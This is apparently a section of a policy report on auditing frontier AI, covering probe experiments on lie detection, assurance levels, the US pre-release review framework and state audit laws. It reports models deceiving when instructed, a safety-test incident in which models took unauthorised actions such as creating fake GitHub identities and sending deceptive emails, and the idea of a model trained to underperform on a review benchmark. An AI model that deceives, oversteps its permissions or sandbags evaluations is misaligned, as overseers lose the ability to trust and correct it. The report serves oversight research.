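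### Fairness gaps and switched answers

The probes' first task was to estimate a fairness gap:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\,\text{average prediction for group A} - \text{average prediction for group B}\,\right|$$

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with gaps of different sizes, and allowed the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Giving the probe access to the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

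An auditor can measure the gap in a loan model's approval rates from its outputs, given enough applicants. If the bank approves 70 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of another, the gap is 15 percentage points. An auditor who compares approval rates for 50 random applicants from each group will typically be off by almost 10 points, which makes the estimate nearly worthless. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error falls to about 1 point. Access to the model's activations adds little because the gap is a property of its outputs. For the same reason, ProPublica could measure the error rates of COMPAS without its formula.

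But an inspector who relies on outputs has to trust that they are real. A dishonest bank could receive a test application, run the model on a similar applicant who gets the opposite decision, and report that result instead. Goyal and colleagues simulated this substitution with 1,500 small classifiers and tested whether the probe could tell honest answers from switched ones.

They scored the probes by AUC, which the Michigan researchers also used for Epic's sepsis alarm. A perfect AUC is 1. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters they had.

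On average, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUC, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably still holds details about the applicant that later layers have lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

Full access raised the average to only about 0.7, although that figure includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance. The simulated developer was also fairly careless, since it handed over the hidden layers from the wrong applicant. A developer that could invent a consistent set of layers would be harder to catch.

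### Lies, and a worked example

The third task used real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are their sizes in billions of parameters). Each model received an instruction either to be truthful or to deceive, then answered whether simple statements, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", were true. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to classify whether the reply was a lie.

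Access again mattered most, but nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output. That layer added 0.13 to the AUC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The table gives the average AUC for two of the models, using the largest probe.

| Model and access | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
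|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, reply and word probabilities | 0.691 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| Mistral, plus one hidden layer | 0.849 | 0.948 | 0.961 |
| Qwen, reply and word probabilities | 0.701 | 0.843 | 0.884 |
| Qwen, plus one hidden layer | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

An auditor of Mistral can reach an AUC of about 0.85 with either one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, or 1,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. In this case, access to the hidden layer substitutes for about 900 extra transcripts. If Mistral's developer refused to open the layer, it could offer those transcripts instead.

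The same offer would leave an auditor of Qwen worse off. A hundred transcripts with one hidden layer give 0.983, while 3,000 without it give 0.884. No number of transcripts tested made up for the missing layer. Averaged over the four models, 100 transcripts with a hidden layer still do better than 3,000 without one, but the gap is smaller (0.92 against 0.90).

An auditor could not have known beforehand which of the four models could be audited without looking inside it. Goyal and colleagues found out because they had full access to all of them. For a closed model, someone with internal access would first have to check whether outsiders could manage without it. The transcripts also need labels marking which replies are lies, and these are easy to produce only when the researcher has told the model to lie.

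The probes did much worse on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question or claiming a personality opposite to the one it normally described. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones.

More access sometimes made this worse. When Llama gave a wrong answer to a user with harmful intentions, probes that saw only the reply and word probabilities scored 0.57, while those with access to every hidden layer scored 0.49. The latter had probably learned to recognize the internal signs of obeying an instruction to deceive, rather than those of lying in general. A regulator that bought a lie detector because of the 0.99 score would greatly overestimate its reliability.

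### How far the results reach

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs and 865 adjustable parameters each. The largest probes were more than 200 times that size, but in an audit of a frontier model, the probes would be much smaller than the model. The lie detection task is more realistic in this respect, but it covers only one kind of audit and relies on a ready-made set of transcripts.

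The simulated auditor also did less than a real one can. It could not choose each question based on the last answer, retrain the model, read its training data or interview staff. Better methods might get more from the same access. On the other hand, the level curves plot the best of the 64 runs, and an auditor with one attempt could not count on doing as well. The exact exchange rates are therefore a poor basis for regulation. The broader pattern is more credible because it has a simple explanation. Outputs are enough to measure a system's average behavior if the auditor can trust them, but access to internals matters more when someone may be hiding something.

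None of these tasks involves finding out why a system failed, which is usually what an investigator wants to know after an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm's AI assistant that begins recommending a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and the documents the assistant consulted, so it can check whether someone planted false information there. Only the company that made the model can check whether someone corrupted its training data. A regulator that sees only the assistant's replies must guess between these causes, and may be unable to reproduce the fault if the maker has since updated the model. More queries would not help much, because the evidence is in records the regulator does not have.

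### Inspecting a system without publishing it

Companies usually reserve white-box access for their own staff. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box access as typical for trusted outside auditors and black-box access as typical for independent researchers and users.

Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can use word probabilities to work out parts of a model's design. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk for know-how, since competitors regularly try to hire them. Several methods allow deep inspection while the weights stay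 with their owner, but they are at very different stages of development.

**On-site inspection** is ready to use. Auditors work at the company's premises, on its machines, under a non-disclosure agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and companies planning a merger let small "clean teams" read each other's secrets in closed environments. METR's visits to OpenAI followed the same approach. The method takes staff time on both sides, and because the company controls the building and the computers, it can watch what the auditors do.

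**Secure remote access** lets an auditor send an analysis to the company's servers, which run it on the model and return only the results. This partly exists already, since OpenAI has long let customers retrain some models this way without seeing the weights. A more flexible design would give auditors a mock model and mock data to build their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real ones. In 2024, Casper and colleagues still considered it an open research problem to make such a system flexible enough for an audit and secure enough for the owner. Someone would also have to settle disputes over which requests to allow.

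A secure enclave is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Running an audit inside one could hide the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the company, so the company could not prepare the model for them. Brundage and colleagues report that the non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

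**Cryptographic proof** is the least mature method. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The company would first publish a digital fingerprint that commits it to one model. With each answer, it would then prove that this model produced the answer from the auditor's input. A bank that switched applicants could not produce a valid proof, so an auditor with only black-box access could detect the switch that defeated the black-box probes.

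The proof would not show that the model was fair or safe, or that the bank used the same model for its customers. It also takes a lot of computation. Charnock and colleagues conclude that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an auditor with complete access to one model can reach the wrong conclusion about a company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit may examine the safest product and miss a riskier system. A perfect audit of OpenAI's public models, for example, would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

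Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combine access to models with time, company records and staff interviews. Each level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Brundage and colleagues estimated the readiness dates in January 2026.

| Level | Access and duration | Can detect | May miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | Already in use |
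| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; interviews across the company; months | Negligence; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; power to examine anything; several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 |
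| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for how it built and manages the system. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model under examination is the one customers use. From AAL-3 up, the auditor no longer assumes the company is honest. This fits the result on switched answers, where access mattered most because the simulated developer was cheating. But the experiments did not test the scale, and nobody has shown that an AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment.

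Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and that the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain. Even the highest is small compared with what a frontier developer spends on computing, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest companies.

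They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 is the only level with a clear record of use. AAL-2 needs no new technology, but their estimate assumed that companies and auditors would invest in ways to protect secrets and agree on standard methods. METR's inquiry at OpenAI had some features of AAL-2, including staff interviews and extensive internal records, but the investigators spent only six days at the company's offices and could not examine its safeguards.

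AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not feasible in January 2026, and the estimates of when they would be depended on large investments beginning soon afterwards. AAL-3 requires reliable records of how a company uses its computing power, so that an auditor can notice an undisclosed training run. It also requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors. AAL-4 adds equipment that can detect tampering with the chips. Brundage and colleagues expect that governments would have to take part in AAL-4, because private auditors lack the necessary legal authority and access to national security information.

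## US government access to unreleased models

American officials have tested frontier models before release since 2024, but like private auditors, they have needed developers' consent. In the summer of 2026, the White House drew up a more formal review and showed the rules only to a group of companies.

### Testing by agreement

The US AI Safety Institute, then part of the measurement agency NIST, signed the first access agreements in August 2024, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after release. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that the institute would suggest safety improvements to the companies and planned to work on these with its British counterpart. The Congressional Research Service's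 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) announced the centre's agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had also renegotiated their agreements to fit the president's AI policy.

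Developers may give CAISI versions of a model with few or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then see capabilities that the model's refusals might otherwise hide.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the May agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. The main cause was probably Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer defences. The White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use it.

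Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open about its results. It disclosed that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off important safety filters, so the disclosure reflected badly on the testers as well as the developers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that the US administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

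### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its full text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to produce a test and a procedure.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, but must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

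The procedure is a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order also calls for terms that protect the developer. They must cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property, as well as what officials may do with the model and what they may disclose.

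Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use it to block a release, but the disclaimer doesn't limit any power they have under other laws.

Suppose a developer is training a model that proves very good at finding flaws in banking software, and hopes to let several banks use it from 1 March 2027. The developer has to ask the government whether the model qualifies, because the threshold is secret. Officials run the benchmark, and the NSA director decides that the model is above the threshold. From 30 January, the government can examine the model. The order does not specify whether officials get the weights or can only query the model, which could determine whether they find something hidden in it. Meanwhile, the developer and the officials agree on which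 banks will have early access, and those banks start using the model on 1 March.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to its partners, although news reports often describe them as ending with public release. The order sets no limit on the partners' head start, so the public may have to wait longer. It also doesn't tell officials what to do if they find something alarming on day 29. It creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA director would have no appeal under it. On paper, the developer doesn't need one, because it can leave the process at any point and release the model.

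### Who has seen the framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. Many observers had expected to read the framework, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as replying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

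OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft of the White House's AI model evaluation framework when staff went through the framework with a larger group on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies in that group. Only companies that take part in the process will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

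People briefed on the meeting described some of the contents to reporters. The table compares their accounts, mostly from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), with the order.

| Question | Executive order | Reported framework | Still not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks | What counts as state of the art, or as a risk |
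| When? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Companies should submit versions as close to release as possible | Whether officials can extend the review |
| How do officials protect the model? | Rules on confidentiality, security and use | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whether officials may use the model for anything but testing |
| Who reviews it? | The NSA director decides whether it qualifies | Officials from several offices | Who has the last word on the findings |
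| Who gets it early? | Partners the developer and government choose together | No details | The criteria, and whether foreign governments can qualify |

Nolan takes the limit on employees' access to mean that a company's own staff could make less use of a model while the government reviews it. If so, the limit could be important, because companies use models internally before anyone outside has examined them, a problem that pre-release testing usually misses. But a review that starts when a model is nearly ready for release comes late to limit internal use, and it would not cover a research model like the one OpenAI never released.

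Conner (2026) also notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose its early access.

### Open models and smaller companies

The framework exempts models with open weights, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios' sources add that the text rules out using the framework to restrict open models after their release.

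The exemption for open models is odd on security grounds. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a check before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one. The practical defence is that open models lag behind the best closed ones, and the Chinese companies that make many of the strongest open models would be unlikely to send them to the NSA.

Some developers of open models fear that less regulation will put them at a disadvantage, because customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish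 the framework.

The complaint about early access seems stronger. A bank that is a trusted partner can use a new model to find and fix flaws in its systems before attackers get it, while banks that are not partners have to wait. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organisations have this access. Without published criteria, a small company cannot tell whether it failed to qualify or was never considered.

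### The lawsuit over the rules

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, asked four federal agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) also sought the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the scheme, but not the classified benchmark. The organisation wanted a quick answer because developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, and the government would have applied the framework to several more by the end of an ordinary lawsuit.

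The complaint contrasts this secrecy with the long accounts that OpenAI and METR published within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluators now trying to prevent another such incident cannot find out whether the government tests for that kind of behaviour.

The first records, 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted, arrived in September. Marcus (2026) posted some of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages showed little beyond the involvement of two senior White House technology officials. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement in September.

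The refusal came with an index that describes each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority;
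- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, which identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information. It wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This appears to conflict with what the White House official implied in August. Officials may have classified the document later, or the official may have been wrong.

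They also claimed Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. That exemption fits the May draft better than it fits a finished document that White House staff had already discussed with several companies.

To withhold the partners' names, the government relied partly on Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information. It said it had derived the names from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. A court may well accept this, because the Supreme Court relaxed the exemption's test in 2019. But Bloch-Wehba objects to using the exemption for records of how the government makes decisions, and that objection applies here too, because officials helped decide who on the companies' lists would get a powerful model first.

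Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November. No release of the framework since then has come to light.

### Is it a licence in practice?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also told reporters that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Their case rests mainly on what the government did to two companies in June, before the framework was finished.

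On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under its export-control powers. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and it suspended access worldwide to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never used this authority to control access to an AI model. The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of organisations that agencies had designated as trusted partners, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. Forlini reports that Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen security in the meantime. Businesses that relied on the models lost access to them without warning, for 19 days by De Mooy's count.

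On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. It said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model widely, and the company did so the next day.

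Officially, the scheme is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this. A developer that ignored the framework would not break any rule in it. The Congressional Research Service concluded in July that the order stopped short of formal licensing. Its worry was the opposite of the critics', that if major developers declined to take part, the order would give the government no way to examine their models.

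A licensing system normally makes it illegal to sell without permission, and the United States has no such system for AI models. But the order's disclaimer did not prevent the June directive, because the Commerce Department acted under a different power. Officials can take a model as good at hacking as Mythos off the market within hours, so its developer would take a considerable commercial risk by declining a 30-day review. The developer faces much of the pressure of a licensing system without the usual protections, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and a right of appeal.

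The withheld messages slightly strengthen the critics' case. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and more than a month before the government finished the framework. So officials were telling companies which partners the government had cleared before there were settled rules for choosing them, and they were still doing so on 17 September.

Still, the evidence is limited in places. OpenAI agreed to a request, and outsiders can't tell what would have happened if it had refused. The controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the government's action over Mythos may have been legitimate. Neither episode shows how officials have used the finished framework. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated the most capable closed models in June and early July, but secrecy has since kept outsiders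 from knowing how many models, if any, officials have delayed.

The think tank also fears favouritism. It imagines a president giving early access to one party's national committee before an election and refusing it to the other, or holding back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. It has no evidence that either has happened. But the administration has been fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to call the company a supply-chain risk, so even a justified restriction on an Anthropic model would look suspicious if officials kept the reasons secret.

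### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a particular model meets it. If the benchmark is faulty, nobody outside the process has both the access and the technical knowledge to notice.

The order does spread the work slightly, since the Treasury and CISA help build the benchmark and the director has to consult others. But they are all part of the same government, and their work is classified. New York's DNA program had the same weakness, since the laboratory that wrote it also validated it.

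The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The first proposal looks practical because the research centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. However, they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking.

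The NSA may also have its own uses for the models. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A third-party auditor is supposed to be independent of the developer's customers, and an intelligence agency is a likely customer for a model that finds flaws in software. The order calls for terms on how the government may use a model during the review, but without the framework, outsiders cannot check whether those terms let officials search for flaws in a foreign government's systems. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors one of several bills on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to take charge.

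### What needs to be secret

There are good reasons to classify the benchmark. A developer that had the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid the review. If the tests include real, unfixed flaws, publishing them would help attackers. A foreign government could infer even from the pattern of the tests which kinds of attack worry American officials most. Reviewers may also learn trade secrets about a model's design. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting such details in federal systems creates a target for hackers, so officials have reason to limit who can see them.

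These arguments are much weaker when applied to the framework. De Mooy accepts that governments should review powerful models before release and should keep some technical details secret. She points out that American export controls have done both for decades. The government published the encryption key length or computing performance at which a product needed a licence, but classified its methods of assessment. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how officials would test their products.

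There is no equally good threshold to publish for AI. Earlier proposals relied on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer knows in advance. But a more efficient method can produce the same abilities with less computation, and further training can add dangerous abilities without exceeding the threshold. De Mooy would therefore use a published threshold only as a first screen and base the decision on tests of what the model can do. A developer would at least know before training whether to expect a review.

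She also wants a time limit on each review, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. The public would get annual figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Knowing that officials had examined nine models and delayed two, for example, would not help an attacker.

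## Laws and bills on outside audits of frontier developers

The White House's review is voluntary, but some state laws are stricter. California can already fine a large developer for failing to publish a safety plan, and starting in 2028, Illinois will be able to fine one for failing to hire an outside auditor.

Lawmakers can require a developer to publish documents, report incidents, undergo an audit or let officials test its models. The developer decides what to include in the documents, and incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. An auditor can compare the documents with what the company does, and a government tester can examine the model itself. None of the three state laws on frontier models gives officials access to a model before release.

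The table compares these laws with the main federal bill and a proposal from OpenAI.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits in January 2028 | Main duties one year after enactment | No date |
| Main duties fall on | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Developers with revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in three years | Large developers |
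| Must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same |
| Must report incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Yes, including some that harm nobody | Yes, if they involve deployed models |
| Outside examination | None | None | Annual audit | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Annual audit; government test before release |
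| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day | Not specified |

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it manages catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These laws therefore do not help someone with a wrong COMPAS score or a patient whose insurer relied on nH Predict.

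### How audits dropped out of two state laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Legiplex's summary, the bill would have required annual outside audits from January 2026 and let the state's attorney general read the full reports.

SB 53, which Newsom signed the following year, was more modest. It mainly requires developers to publish safety protocols, report the most critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener. Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* adds that developers must report an imminent danger within 24 hours.

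When New York's RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's signature, MultiState (2025) suggested that she might request amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act follows California's template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates had wanted audits in both states, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that neither law kept the requirement.

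The outside audit requirement survived in Illinois with little opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits (Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

Illinois shortened the deadline for reporting incidents but kept California's narrow definition of an incident, so its law would probably not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack either.

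### What an Illinois auditor may see

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer has met the act's publishing and risk-management requirements, which include following the developer's own framework.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. But a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different firm the next year, and auditors will know this.

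Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer may make them read the material on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and bind them to confidentiality. The law does not mention weights or a right to run the model. An auditor could argue that it must run the model to check some promises, such as a promise that a filter blocks questions about nerve agents, but the developer could dispute this. An audit might therefore reach only the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels or go well beyond it.

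The auditor's report must say whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

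Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for the report, the law entitles them only to a redacted version. California's vetoed bill would have given its attorney general the full text. In Illinois, the only outsiders sure to know what the developer removed are the auditors it hired, who may have to keep it confidential.

Suppose a company's framework promises outside testers three weeks with every new model, but the company releases one after five days of testing. The auditor finds the dates in the company's records and has to describe the deviation and the company's reasons. The attorney general can then sue. If the framework had promised only "appropriate external testing", the auditor might have found nothing wrong. The law requires frameworks to cover certain subjects but lets developers decide how strict their promises are,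 so a company with vague promises can do better in an audit than a more ambitious competitor.

The Illinois General Assembly capped the fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. Because the audit requirement applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, a first fine is always less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. It may also be less than the cost of a thorough audit, which Brundage and colleagues put at $1 million or more. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit probably deters companies more than the fine does.

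The law is better on internal use. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage the risks of models they use internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. An auditor could therefore ask how OpenAI supervised an unreleased research model and whether the safeguards worked, subjects that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation. Developers must also send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

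Employees who work on safety incidents get some protection if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. This protection does not cover reports to independent evaluators, so a researcher in Tomek Korbak's position could not rely on it for anything said to METR.

### The White House accord

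On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to assess them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

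Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, but it carries no penalties. It also leaves more to the companies than the Illinois law does, because audit reports go to a committee of the audited company's own board. A board can act on a bad report faster than a court can, but its members are also responsible for the company's profits.

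Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. Robin Jia, an academic they interviewed, doubted the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing". According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Its main advantage for the companies may be that it gives them time to begin audits on their own terms while Congress argues about compulsory ones.

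### The Federal Trade Commission's older power

Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can use subpoenas to compel companies to hand over internal documents they would not otherwise publish. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations.

This power differs in purpose from an annual audit. The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices, so it needs some reason to suspect a company, and its investigators' job is not to judge whether a model is safe. The power is most useful when a company has made a specific public claim that investigators can compare with internal records. Compulsory safety frameworks should therefore make the FTC's work easier. The accord might too, if a company publicly promises to hire an independent auditor and never does.

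A bipartisan group of senators wants to give the FTC a more regular role. Their bill, from Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, would have the agency enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill on audits is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House in July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

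The federal bill's main duties depend on spending as well as revenue. A start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI in three years but earned only $60 million would have to meet them, but not the main state requirements. A start-up with no revenue would be exempt from both, however much it spent.

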